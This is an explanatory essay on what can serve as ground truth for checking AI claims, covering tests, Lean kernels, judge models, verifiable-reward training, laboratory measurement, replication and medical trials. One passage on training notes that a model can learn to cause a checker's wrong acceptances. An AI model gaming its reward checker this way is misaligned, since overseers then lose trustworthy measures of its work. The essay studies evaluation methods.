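# What Can Serve as Ground Truth for Checking AI Claims Outside Code and Mathematics

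## What it means to check a claim against the world

Checking a claim means comparing it with something other than the claim itself. People who build and test AI systems call this reference the ground truth, and they use it to score claims as right or wrong. If an AI model writes a program and claims that it sorts lists of numbers, anyone can give the program the list 3, 1, 2, see whether it returns 1, 2, 3, and repeat this with ten thousand other lists in a few seconds. A claim that a certain drug will help a certain patient can't be tested this way. The patient can't both take the drug and go without it, and whatever follows may take months to show and may have another cause. Most claims about medicine, law, policy and science are more like the drug claim than the sorting claim, and it is far from obvious what could serve as ground truth for them.

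### Tests and proof checkers

A software test pairs an input with a condition that the output must meet. A sorting program, for example, must return exactly the numbers it was given, ordered from smallest to largest. If the test checked only the order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. A computer can check both requirements almost instantly and at almost no cost, and a sceptic who reruns the test gets the same result as the program's author. The result doesn't depend on what the author says in the program's favour, which matters a good deal when the author is a fluent language model.

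Mathematics has a counterpart in proof assistants such as Lean. A user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that one kernel can recheck all of Mathlib, a mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, so a user who distrusts one can run the same proof through the others. Users had reason for distrust, since in August 2026 Lean's developers published two accounts of bugs in the official kernel. Anthropic's Claude models, under heavy human supervision, wrote one of the new kernels and a proof of its consistency, which the official kernel then checked. So an AI system can build a trustworthy checker, provided people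 have grounds for trusting it other than the system's own word.

Both kinds of check have limits, even in code and mathematics. A test covers only the cases it runs, so a sorting program that mishandles repeated numbers will pass any test suite in which no number repeats. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold, the models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%. Longer test suites can also reject correct programs. On another problem set, MBPP, about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones turned out on inspection to be correct.

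Lean's kernel can establish that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement is the one the author meant, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. The mathematics blog Xena gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

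That slip is harmless, because nobody could complete a proof of a false statement. The dangerous slips produce a statement that can be proved but is not the one intended. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 in which the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The main result of one such paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the machine check does not extend to the conjecture itself. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and logged 4,833 findings, 398 of them certified by machine, including theorems that hold only because their assumptions can never all be true. To catch such faults, someone has to read the formal statement and compare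 it with the intended one. This can take a lot of reading. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on some 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

### Ground truth, proxies and judge models

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* defines "ground truth" in general use as information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence. In AI, the term means the answers in a data set that developers treat as correct, which may not be true. For example, a hiring tool may learn from files labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate", and those labels are only as reliable as whoever or whatever assigned them. The article draws on 11 months of observing managers at a large health care organisation as they tried out five AI tools. Vendors had promised impressive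 performance for each, but several did extremely poorly in the trials. The article advises buyers to look beyond a tool's accuracy figure and ask what answers were used to calculate it.

Often the reference is a proxy, something easier to check that stands in for the fact of interest. Passing tests on ten thousand lists is a very good proxy for sorting every list correctly. Other proxies are much looser. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, rates the gap between proxy and goal as low for mathematics with a single final answer and medium for questions answered by search. Search answers are commonly scored with F1, which is exact and repeatable but measures word overlap with the reference rather than whether the answer is correct. If the reference is "12 March 2019" and the model answers "12 March 2018", two of the three words match, so the model earns 0.67 for a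 wrong date.

Whole benchmarks can also be proxies. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or reasoning. A high score on a multiple-choice science test is good evidence that a model can answer questions of that kind, but using the score to support a claim about reasoning in general requires a further argument, which developers often leave out.

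When no program can compare an answer with a reference, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. The weakness of judge models is a high false acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that a checker passes as correct. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. It had a known answer to compare against, so there is little reason to expect a judge to do better on a legal memorandum, which has no such answer.

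### Four things that can stand behind a claim

Claims about a single hospital patient can require different kinds of evidence. Whether the potassium in her blood is too high depends on her physical state. Whether her chart gives a potassium value of 5.9 depends only on the record, even if the record is wrong about her blood. Whether the regulator has approved a certain drug for her condition depends on an official act, and whether she is well enough to go home depends, in practice, on a doctor's judgment. An AI system could make all four claims in one paragraph with the same confidence, but each would have to be checked against a different source.

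The philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute and institutional facts explains why an official act belongs on this list in its own right. Brute facts can hold without any human institution, but an institutional fact holds because a recognised body or practice makes it hold. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) notes that a knife cuts because of its physical structure, whereas a twenty-dollar bill pays for things because people collectively accept it as money. Under his formula for institutional facts, "X counts as Y in context C", a declaration can create the fact it declares, as when a legislature enacts a law. Searle observes in *What is an Institution?* that economics is largely about institutional facts such as money, interest rates and employment. Much of what AI systems say about policy therefore concerns facts of this kind.

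In an exchange with Searle, published as Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Barry Smith argued that an institutional fact can differ from what the official record contains. Smith pointed out that a deed records a property right but is not itself the right. Someone who murders a homeowner and doctors the registry may be accepted by everyone as the owner without being the owner. Smith's historical example is East Germany, where between 1945 and 1949 the authorities blacked out old titles in the land registers, or removed the pages, and wrote in new ones. Searle replied that calling the murderer's title false already appeals to preferred criteria for ownership, which ought to override what people happen to believe. He added that an institutional fact can outlast the act that created it, as when a promise made on Tuesday still binds on Friday.

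The two positions lead to much the same advice for checking claims. The register is strong evidence and usually the best available, but it can be wrong, and when it is, the institution's own rules determine what would correct it. A system that looks up an owner's name in the register has therefore checked ownership only to the extent that the register is reliable.

### Why "non-linguistic" does not mean "unwritten"

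A non-linguistic ground truth is a reference fixed by something other than text, although almost every such reference reaches the checker as text. For example, a laboratory analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample and prints "5.9 mmol/L". The concentration in the sample determines whether the printout is right. If a clerk copies the figure as 9.5, the chart is wrong because it no longer matches the sample.

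A statute is a harder case because it consists entirely of words. But those words become law only through a vote, a signature or whatever other procedure the constitution requires. A rejected bill may contain exactly the same sentences as an enacted one, including the clause stating when it takes effect, and still bind nobody. Misquoting the statute, even on a thousand web pages, does not change it. Searle would add that language helps create every institutional fact, since such facts exist only insofar as people represent them as existing. That is compatible with the definition, which excludes only a text used as evidence for its own claims.

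The two examples differ when the writing contains a mistake. A misprinted laboratory value is wrong about the blood, but a badly drafted section of a statute may still be the law until the legislature amends it, because the text is part of what the official act put in force.

### Comparing one authority with another

Six properties decide how much a reference is worth as a check. The table applies them to the two claims from the beginning.

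| Criterion | Question | Sorting program | Drug for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the claimant | Could the claimant sway the verdict? | No, if someone else writes the tests | No, if others record the outcome |
| Repeatability | Would a second check agree? | Yes | Doubtful, since the patient's condition changes |
| Coverage | What share of the relevant facts does the reference contain? | The cases tested, out of endlessly many | This patient's outcome on the drug, never the outcome without it |
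| Cost | What does one check take? | Almost nothing | Staff time and laboratory work, or a whole trial |
| Delay | How long until the verdict? | Seconds | Days to years |
| Closeness to the fact that matters | How much of a proxy is it? | Very close | Survival is close, a blood value less so |

These properties can conflict. A blood test is cheap and gives a result within hours, but the patient cares about getting better, and blood values don't always track recovery. Delay is a particular problem for an evidence gate, a rule that lets a system assert a claim only if the claim passes a check, because a user is waiting for the answer. Independence is easy to overestimate when several models act as judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes, because the models' errors were correlated.

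### Why training needs a check that can run many times

A check that is good enough to grade a model can also be used to train one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. The training recipe Tülu 3 introduced the term, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. In DeepSeek-R1's version, each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. The procedure then scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for all attempts at that problem and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the model shifts towards whatever the successes had in common. If all eight pass or all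 eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Training can require a very large number of checks. A training run with 128 problems per step, eight attempts at each problem and 500 steps calls the checker 512,000 times. Unit tests can be run that many times, but clinical trials take too long. In discussing what holds medicine back, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) notes that trials take years.

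A checker's errors change the rewards a model is trained on. The average reward is 1 minus the false rejection rate for a right answer, and equals the false acceptance rate for a wrong one. The model learns from the difference between these rewards, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With the MATH-500 figures, the difference is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and about 0.50 for the judge model, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. This calculation assumes random errors, which Gupta and Joshi conclude mostly just slow learning. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to cause are worse, and can make training stall or collapse even when they are rare at the start.

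Researchers disagree about how far the method extends beyond code and mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts factual questions among the verifiable domains, with a database lookup as the check, but this works only for facts the database covers. Whether an answer can be checked depends as much on its form as on its subject. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that "verifiable" data typically have short answers that a program can match, which excludes even a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose. For longer answers, some developers train models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies.

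This difference in training seems to show up in what models can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, and cite their own trial, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. The evaluation group METR added tasks that call for judgment to its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the two kinds of task have different ground truth, since programs mark the verifiable tasks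 and people's opinions decide the open-ended ones, so strict reviewers would widen the gap by themselves. Strictness alone seems unlikely to explain why METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but ruling it out would require a second panel of reviewers who didn't know which designs came from people.

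## Measurements and experiments in science

Outside code and mathematics, physical measurement is the closest equivalent to a software test. If an AI model claims that a particular solar cell turns 21% of the light falling on it into electricity, a technician can check by putting the cell under a lamp of known brightness and measuring its electrical output. But a measurement can check only claims about the thing measured. Many scientific claims are about what researchers have published or what causes what, and those need other checks.

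### From a reading to a result

*Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (Venner, 2022) takes up the philosopher Eran Tal's distinction between an instrument's indication and a measurement outcome. The indication is whatever the instrument shows, such as the height of a column of mercury. The outcome is a claim about the object, for example that a bath of water is at 36.9 °C, give or take 0.1. Calibration lets us infer the outcome from the indication. Suppose a thermometer shows 0.3 °C in melting ice and 100.3 °C in water boiling at sea level. It reads 0.3 too high at both points, so we correct a reading of 37.2 in the bath to 36.9. With a stated error of 0.1, the measurement is precise enough to refute a claim that the bath is at 38 °C, but not to establish whether the bath is above 36.95.

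Repeating a measurement reduces only some errors. If readings scatter at random, the average of nine scatters only a third as much as a single reading. But a calibration error affects all nine equally, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Finding it requires a different instrument, preferably in a different laboratory.

Measurements of solar cell efficiency show how such an error can go unnoticed. A technician measures the cell's voltage when no current flows, its current per square centimetre when short-circuited, and its fill factor, which is its maximum power per square centimetre divided by the product of the first two. A cell with 1.10 volts, 24.0 milliamps and a fill factor of 0.80 delivers 21.1 milliwatts per square centimetre. The standard test lamp should supply 100, so the efficiency is calculated as 21.1%. If the lamp is 10% too bright, the measured current is about 10% too high, and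 repeated measurements of a cell with a true efficiency of about 19.2% all give 21.1%.

Philosophers have a more general worry about how measurements could check theories independently if every measurement presupposes theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading is good evidence only if certain theoretical claims are true, whether or not the user has heard of them.

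One reply, from *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, is that Galileo measured temperature in 1592 and Fahrenheit invented the mercury thermometer about a century later, long before physicists established the conservation of energy. The article concedes that precise calibration relies on theories of heat. *Instruments in Scientific Practice* makes the narrower point that an instrument keeps giving the same reading after the theory changes, even if scientists then interpret it differently.

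For checking claims, it matters most whether the instrument relies on the theory being tested. Measuring a solar cell relies on a good deal of electrical theory, but not on the assumption that a new additive improves solar cells, so the measurement can show that the additive doesn't work. The objection has force when the instrument does rely on the theory being tested. For example, if a thermometer's maker assumed that water always boils at the same temperature, nobody can use that thermometer to show that it does.

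### Values, records and causes

An AI research assistant might make three kinds of claims about perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals that many laboratories are developing for solar cells. "This cell has an efficiency of 21%" is a claim about a value, which a laboratory can check by measuring the cell. "The highest efficiency published for this material by 2021 was 21%" is a claim about the published record, which has to be checked by searching the papers because measuring a cell can't test it. "Adding this salt raises the efficiency" is a claim about a cause. To check it, a laboratory has to make cells with and without the salt, keep everything else the same, and compare their efficiencies.

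A model can repeat a published efficiency accurately and still be wrong about the cell's actual efficiency, as with the potassium value in the hospital chart. This matters because most AI systems that answer scientific questions work from papers, but a user who asks how well a material performs usually wants to know its actual performance.

### AI judges with and without an answer key

A program can compute the answers to questions about the record if someone has first put the record into a table. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics*, did this with 45,441 records of individual solar cells. From the table they generated 755 questions with computed answers. The questions include what the best efficiency in a named paper is, how many papers combine two given materials, what the median voltage is for a class of cells,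 and which of two materials gives the higher median efficiency and by how much.

Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, answered every question under six set-ups. In one it relied on memory, in four it received passages found by different search methods, and in the last it received passages and could also query the table in the database language SQL. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), the same researchers used the resulting 4,530 answers to test judge models. A program first marked the answers against the key, with a fixed tolerance for each type of question. For example, a median had to be within 5%, and a count had to be exact. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct overall, with a low of 4.2% from memory and a high of 52.6% with SQL.

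Three judge models, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B itself and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then marked the same answers without being told which set-up had produced them. Each judge worked under three conditions: with the answer key and the tolerance, with the retrieved material but no key, and with only the question and the answer. For the SQL set-up, the retrieved material included the queries and their results.

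| Judge | What the judge saw | Cohen's kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy reported (true figure 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
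| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. This correction matters here because most answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would agree with the key 79.6% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

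With the retrieved material, Claude's marks agreed with the key on 86.1% of answers. Chance agreement is the probability that the two sets of marks would match if they were independent. The key lists 20.4% of answers as correct and Claude marked 20.8% correct, so chance agreement is 0.204 × 0.208 + 0.796 × 0.792, or about 67.3%. Kappa is (0.861 − 0.673) ÷ (1 − 0.673), or about 0.575, which matches the published 0.576 apart from rounding.

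In the same row, Claude reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, but it misjudged roughly one answer in seven. Of the 4,530 answers, about 924 were correct and 3,606 were wrong. Claude rejected about 307 of the correct ones and accepted about 321 of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. A developer who wanted only the average score would get a good estimate by luck, but a user checking one particular answer would have much less reason to trust Claude's verdict, since about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

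The retrieved passages helped Claude so little because they contained little of the evidence. A judge saw at most eight passages of 300 words each. Han and colleagues found that such passages covered less than 5% of the papers needed for questions that required listing papers, counting them or finding a maximum. Even for questions about a single named paper, Claude accepted 30.0% of the wrong answers when it had passages. A paper may describe many cells besides its best one, and an excerpt doesn't always show which cell a value belongs to.

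Wrong answers from the best set-up, SQL, were the hardest to catch. When Claude saw only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong SQL answers, compared with 6 to 11% of those from the text-based set-ups. An answer computed from real records with a slightly wrong filter looks just like one with the right filter. Seeing the queries helped Claude notice errors such as calculating a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong SQL answers. With the answer key, it accepted 0.8%.

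The two Qwen judges did worse. Without the key or the retrieved material, both ranked the memory-only set-up first of the six, although it was by far the worst. Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers, and those it wrote from memory may have been just the kind it would rate as plausible.

Given the key, a judge only has to compare two values under a stated tolerance, so Claude's near-perfect kappa of 0.982 is evidence that it can make that comparison reliably, not that it knows much about solar cells. The result is still useful because not every model can do this reliably. Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers even when it had the key.

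### What the solar cell key establishes

Han and colleagues call their ground truth "mathematically absolute". That is true of the arithmetic, since anyone who runs the same query on the same table will get the same answer. But the table holds values reported in papers, so the answer key reflects each cell's reported performance, which may differ from its actual performance.

For papers from 2022 onwards, the researchers kept a record only if voltage × current × fill factor came within 5% of the stated efficiency. This catches many copying errors but not the error from the overly bright lamp described above, because the inflated current still matches the inflated efficiency. For the older records, which human curators had collected, the only stated filter was an efficiency between 0.1% and 30%.

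The researchers later found 13 doubtful entries in the human-curated set, with efficiencies more than 1.5 percentage points above the single-junction record for their year. At least seven came from papers on cells for indoor or dim light, where the incoming power is much lower and the efficiency is not comparable with one measured in standard sunlight. Six of the 755 answers depend on these entries. Leaving those questions out changes kappa by at most 0.005, so the comparison of judges still holds, but a user who asked for the best cell of one of those years could get a misleading answer that the key marks as correct.

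Coverage is a larger problem for the recent half of the questions. The researchers collected 27,511 papers published since 2022, but the table has records from only 1,456 of them, about 5%. Many of the others may not describe any cells, but a system that correctly counted every paper on a certain material would still probably disagree with a key computed from such a small share. For these questions, the key can serve as ground truth about the table's contents, but it is only a proxy for the literature.

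The recent records may not be independent of the judge, since Claude helped extract them from the papers and a Claude model then served as the judge. If both misread a paper in the same way, the judge would appear to be right. Models still make mistakes in extraction. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and its scores for identifying a cell's architecture range from 0.398 for GPT-4o to 0.934 for Claude Opus 4. The 5% filter can't detect a wrong architecture or material, because it checks only the four performance figures. The key is still far better than a judge's unaided opinion, but finding out how a cell performs requires measuring the cell itself.

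### Laboratory tests of AI hypotheses

When a model proposes something new, there may be no record to check it against, so somebody has to make it and test it. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* reports that the developers of Perovskite-R1, a model that recommends additives for solar cells, built complete cells to see whether the additives worked. Such tests are still few. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" and describes each biomedical test as slow, costly and only partially informative.

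A hit rate means little without a comparison group, because some hypotheses would succeed whoever proposed them. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared drug targets suggested by an AI with targets chosen by a researcher. The team asked Google's AI co-scientist, a multi-agent system built on Gemini 2.0, for testable ideas about liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. It suggested blocking three targets that regulate how genes are switched on and off. One of the researchers chose two other targets after reviewing the literature. The team then grew tiny liver-like structures, called organoids, from human stem cells, added a protein that causes scarring, and measured whether drugs against each target reduced the scarring.

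Drugs against two of the AI's three targets worked without poisoning the cells, and drugs against the scientist's two targets did not. This is encouraging, but five targets is a small sample. If two of the five were bound to succeed and the AI had no special skill, there would still be a 3 in 10 chance that both were among its three. Experts share the credit with the AI, since *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* states that they selected the three hypotheses from those the system had ranked highest. An organoid is also only a proxy for a patient, and Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in clinical trials.

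Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a much larger test. Two Claude models designed small proteins meant to bind to 15 target proteins, an early step in making some drugs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10 to 15%, based on a public collection of earlier designs. That comparison is loose because the earlier designs were for a different mix of targets and their makers may have had less computing power.

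The result for a single protein, RBX1, is a better comparison. Adaptyv Bio had held a public competition to design binders for it, and 3.7% of the entrants' designs worked. For one Claude model, 12 of 30 designs worked, or 40%. Luck can't explain a gap that large, although differences in computing power might explain part of it. An experiment may also be inconclusive. Anthropic had originally chosen 16 targets, but one of the proteins clumped together and stuck to everything, so the data for it didn't show whether the designs worked.

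The choice of controls matters as much as the number of tests. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, had GPT-4 propose 12 pairs of existing non-cancer drugs and tested them on breast cancer cells. A pair scored above zero if it worked better than the stronger of its two drugs alone. Three pairs outscored both positive controls, which were pairs of standard cancer drugs expected to do well. However, GPT-4 had also chosen the controls. One scored −2.59 and the other 1.02, so a pair needed only to score above 1.02 to beat both. The researchers concede that they might have done better to choose the controls themselves. Pairs drawn at random from similar drugs would have been a more informative comparison.

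After seeing the first results, GPT-4 proposed four new pairs, and three of them scored above zero. The researchers also retested three successful pairs from the first round. All three scored above zero again, though one fell from 2.49 to 1.10.

An AI system can't get a good result in these experiments by arguing persuasively, as it can with a judge model. *Closing the Empirical Loop* reports on AI agents that ran psychology studies with human participants and had to register their hypotheses before they saw any data. In one study on visual memory, two of the five hypotheses received partial support and the other three received none.

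### When a finding fails to replicate

A successful experiment is still a single result. In direct replication, independent investigators repeat an experiment to see whether they get the same result. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, describes this as the gold standard. He notes that large replication efforts in preclinical biomedicine, the field of the liver and breast cancer experiments, have reported failure rates of 80% or more.

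The largest recent effort in the social sciences did better, but not by much. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Most replications had samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so small samples alone can't explain the failures. The typical effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage is to be expected, because the project replicated only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to produce them.

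An AI system that accurately summarised those papers would have presented many findings that did not hold up. Every statement of the form "the study found X" could be correct even though X was doubtful, so checking the statement against the cited paper can't reveal that X is doubtful.

An easier check is to rerun a paper's analysis on its own data. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles they examined when they started from the articles' final data, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. AI can now do this work in bulk. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 packages of data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles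 or their appendices. These flags may be mistaken or trivial. Rerunning an analysis can show whether the published numbers follow from the data, but not whether new data would give the same result.

Even a new experiment may not settle the matter. Suppose an original study estimates an effect of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12, and a replication estimates 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. By one common criterion the replication failed, because the original result is statistically significant and the new one is not. By another criterion it succeeded, because 0.10 is within the range, about 0.02 to 0.58, that could be expected from a replication of a true effect given the uncertainty in both studies.

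Researchers have no agreed way to choose between such criteria. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied thirteen, and the share of successful replications ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which was used. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined how well most of these methods work at that project's sample sizes, and concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite verdict. They prefer to combine the two studies into a single estimate of the effect, corrected for the original having been selected for its positive result. Their combined estimates were much closer to the replication results than to the original ones. For checking an AI claim that an effect exists, such an estimate with its margin of error is a better reference than a label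 of "replicated" or "failed", although it is harder to convert into the 1 or 0 that an automatic checker returns.

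## Patient outcomes and laboratory tests in medicine

A pathologist can check fairly directly whether a woman has breast cancer by examining the suspect tissue under a microscope. It is much harder to check whether a particular drug will help her, because she can't both take it and go without it. AI systems in medicine make both kinds of claim, and a good reference for checking a diagnosis is often a poor one for checking a treatment. The table ranks five common references for each kind of claim.

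| Reference | For "she has this disease" | For "this drug will help her" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or laboratory result | Best | Weak, since a better test result may not mean better health | Doctors test only some patients |
| Later course of the disease | Second best | Weak without a comparison group | Takes months or years |
| Outcome under randomised treatment | Rarely relevant | Best | Needs many patients and gives only an average |
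| Clinical guideline | Supplies criteria but no diagnosis | Second best if it rests on trials | Slow to change, and written for typical patients |
| Drug label | Not relevant | Useful for approved uses only | Written to regulate marketing |

A guideline that summarises several large trials is better evidence about a drug than one patient's recovery. But it can't be better evidence than the trials, and some guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

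### The missing counterfactual

If a patient with a sore throat takes an antibiotic and feels better within a week, the antibiotic may have cured her, or she might have recovered anyway. The drug's effect on her is the difference between her outcome with it, Y₁, and her outcome without it, Y₀. Only one of these outcomes happens, and researchers call the other the counterfactual. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes. They also point out that the missing counterfactual limits how much doctors can learn about treatment from their own patients.

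A randomised trial avoids the problem for groups. The average of Y₁ − Y₀ over many patients equals the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀, and those two averages can come from different people. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the untreated group's outcomes show, apart from chance differences, what would have happened to the treated group without it. But the result is only an average. A drug that saves three patients in a hundred and kills two others has a net benefit of one life per hundred patients, and the totals don't show which patients it saved or killed. Even a perfect trial can only provide evidence about how likely the drug is to help a particular patient.

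Trials finish sooner if they measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy that changes before the outcome itself, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. Kaul and Khurshid recall that medical research was relying too heavily on surrogates by the 1990s, and they see the same mistake in medical AI. For example, developers may score a colonoscopy AI on how many polyps it finds. But removing a polyp helps only if the polyp would have become dangerous within the patient's lifetime and the doctor removes it in time, and the procedure can perforate the bowel. Randomised trials showed that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer was less worthwhile than doctors had expected.

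### Cancers found between screenings

A biopsy is excellent evidence about the woman who has one, but doctors rarely biopsy a woman whose mammogram looks normal. This causes verification bias. Suppose a screening test flags 70 of 100 women who have breast cancer. If doctors biopsy only the women the test flags, they confirm 70 cancers and miss the other 30, so the test's sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, appears to be 100%. If 25 of the missed cancers cause symptoms within two years, counting them lowers the estimate to 70 out of 95, or 74%. The true figure is 70%, so follow-up removes most of the bias but not all of it.

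The usual remedy is to combine the two references. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, counted a woman as having cancer if a laboratory confirmed it, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, another study of the same Danish region, shows how much follow-up can change a comparison between AI and radiologists. It covers 249,402 screenings, each originally read by two radiologists. The researchers ran an AI system on the old images and set its threshold so that it raised about as many false alarms as the first radiologist. Of the cancers confirmed after screening, the AI flagged 1,156 and the first radiologists 1,252. Of the interval cancers, which were found only later, the AI flagged 117 and the first radiologists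 39. The AI therefore flagged 96 fewer cancers than the first radiologists without follow-up, but only 18 fewer with it. The radiologists had an advantage in the comparison without follow-up because their own suspicions had helped decide which women had further tests.

A tumour can appear or grow quickly between two screenings, so an interval cancer isn't always one that the earlier screening missed. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classed them as showing a visible cancer, showing minimal signs or truly negative. Because not all interval cancers were missed, their number is most informative when a study compares it between two similar groups of women.

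A Swedish trial made that comparison by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and it marked suspicious areas. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, but it could not show how many cancers each method had missed.

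The follow-up found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so AI met that standard, but the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer had a negative screening result.

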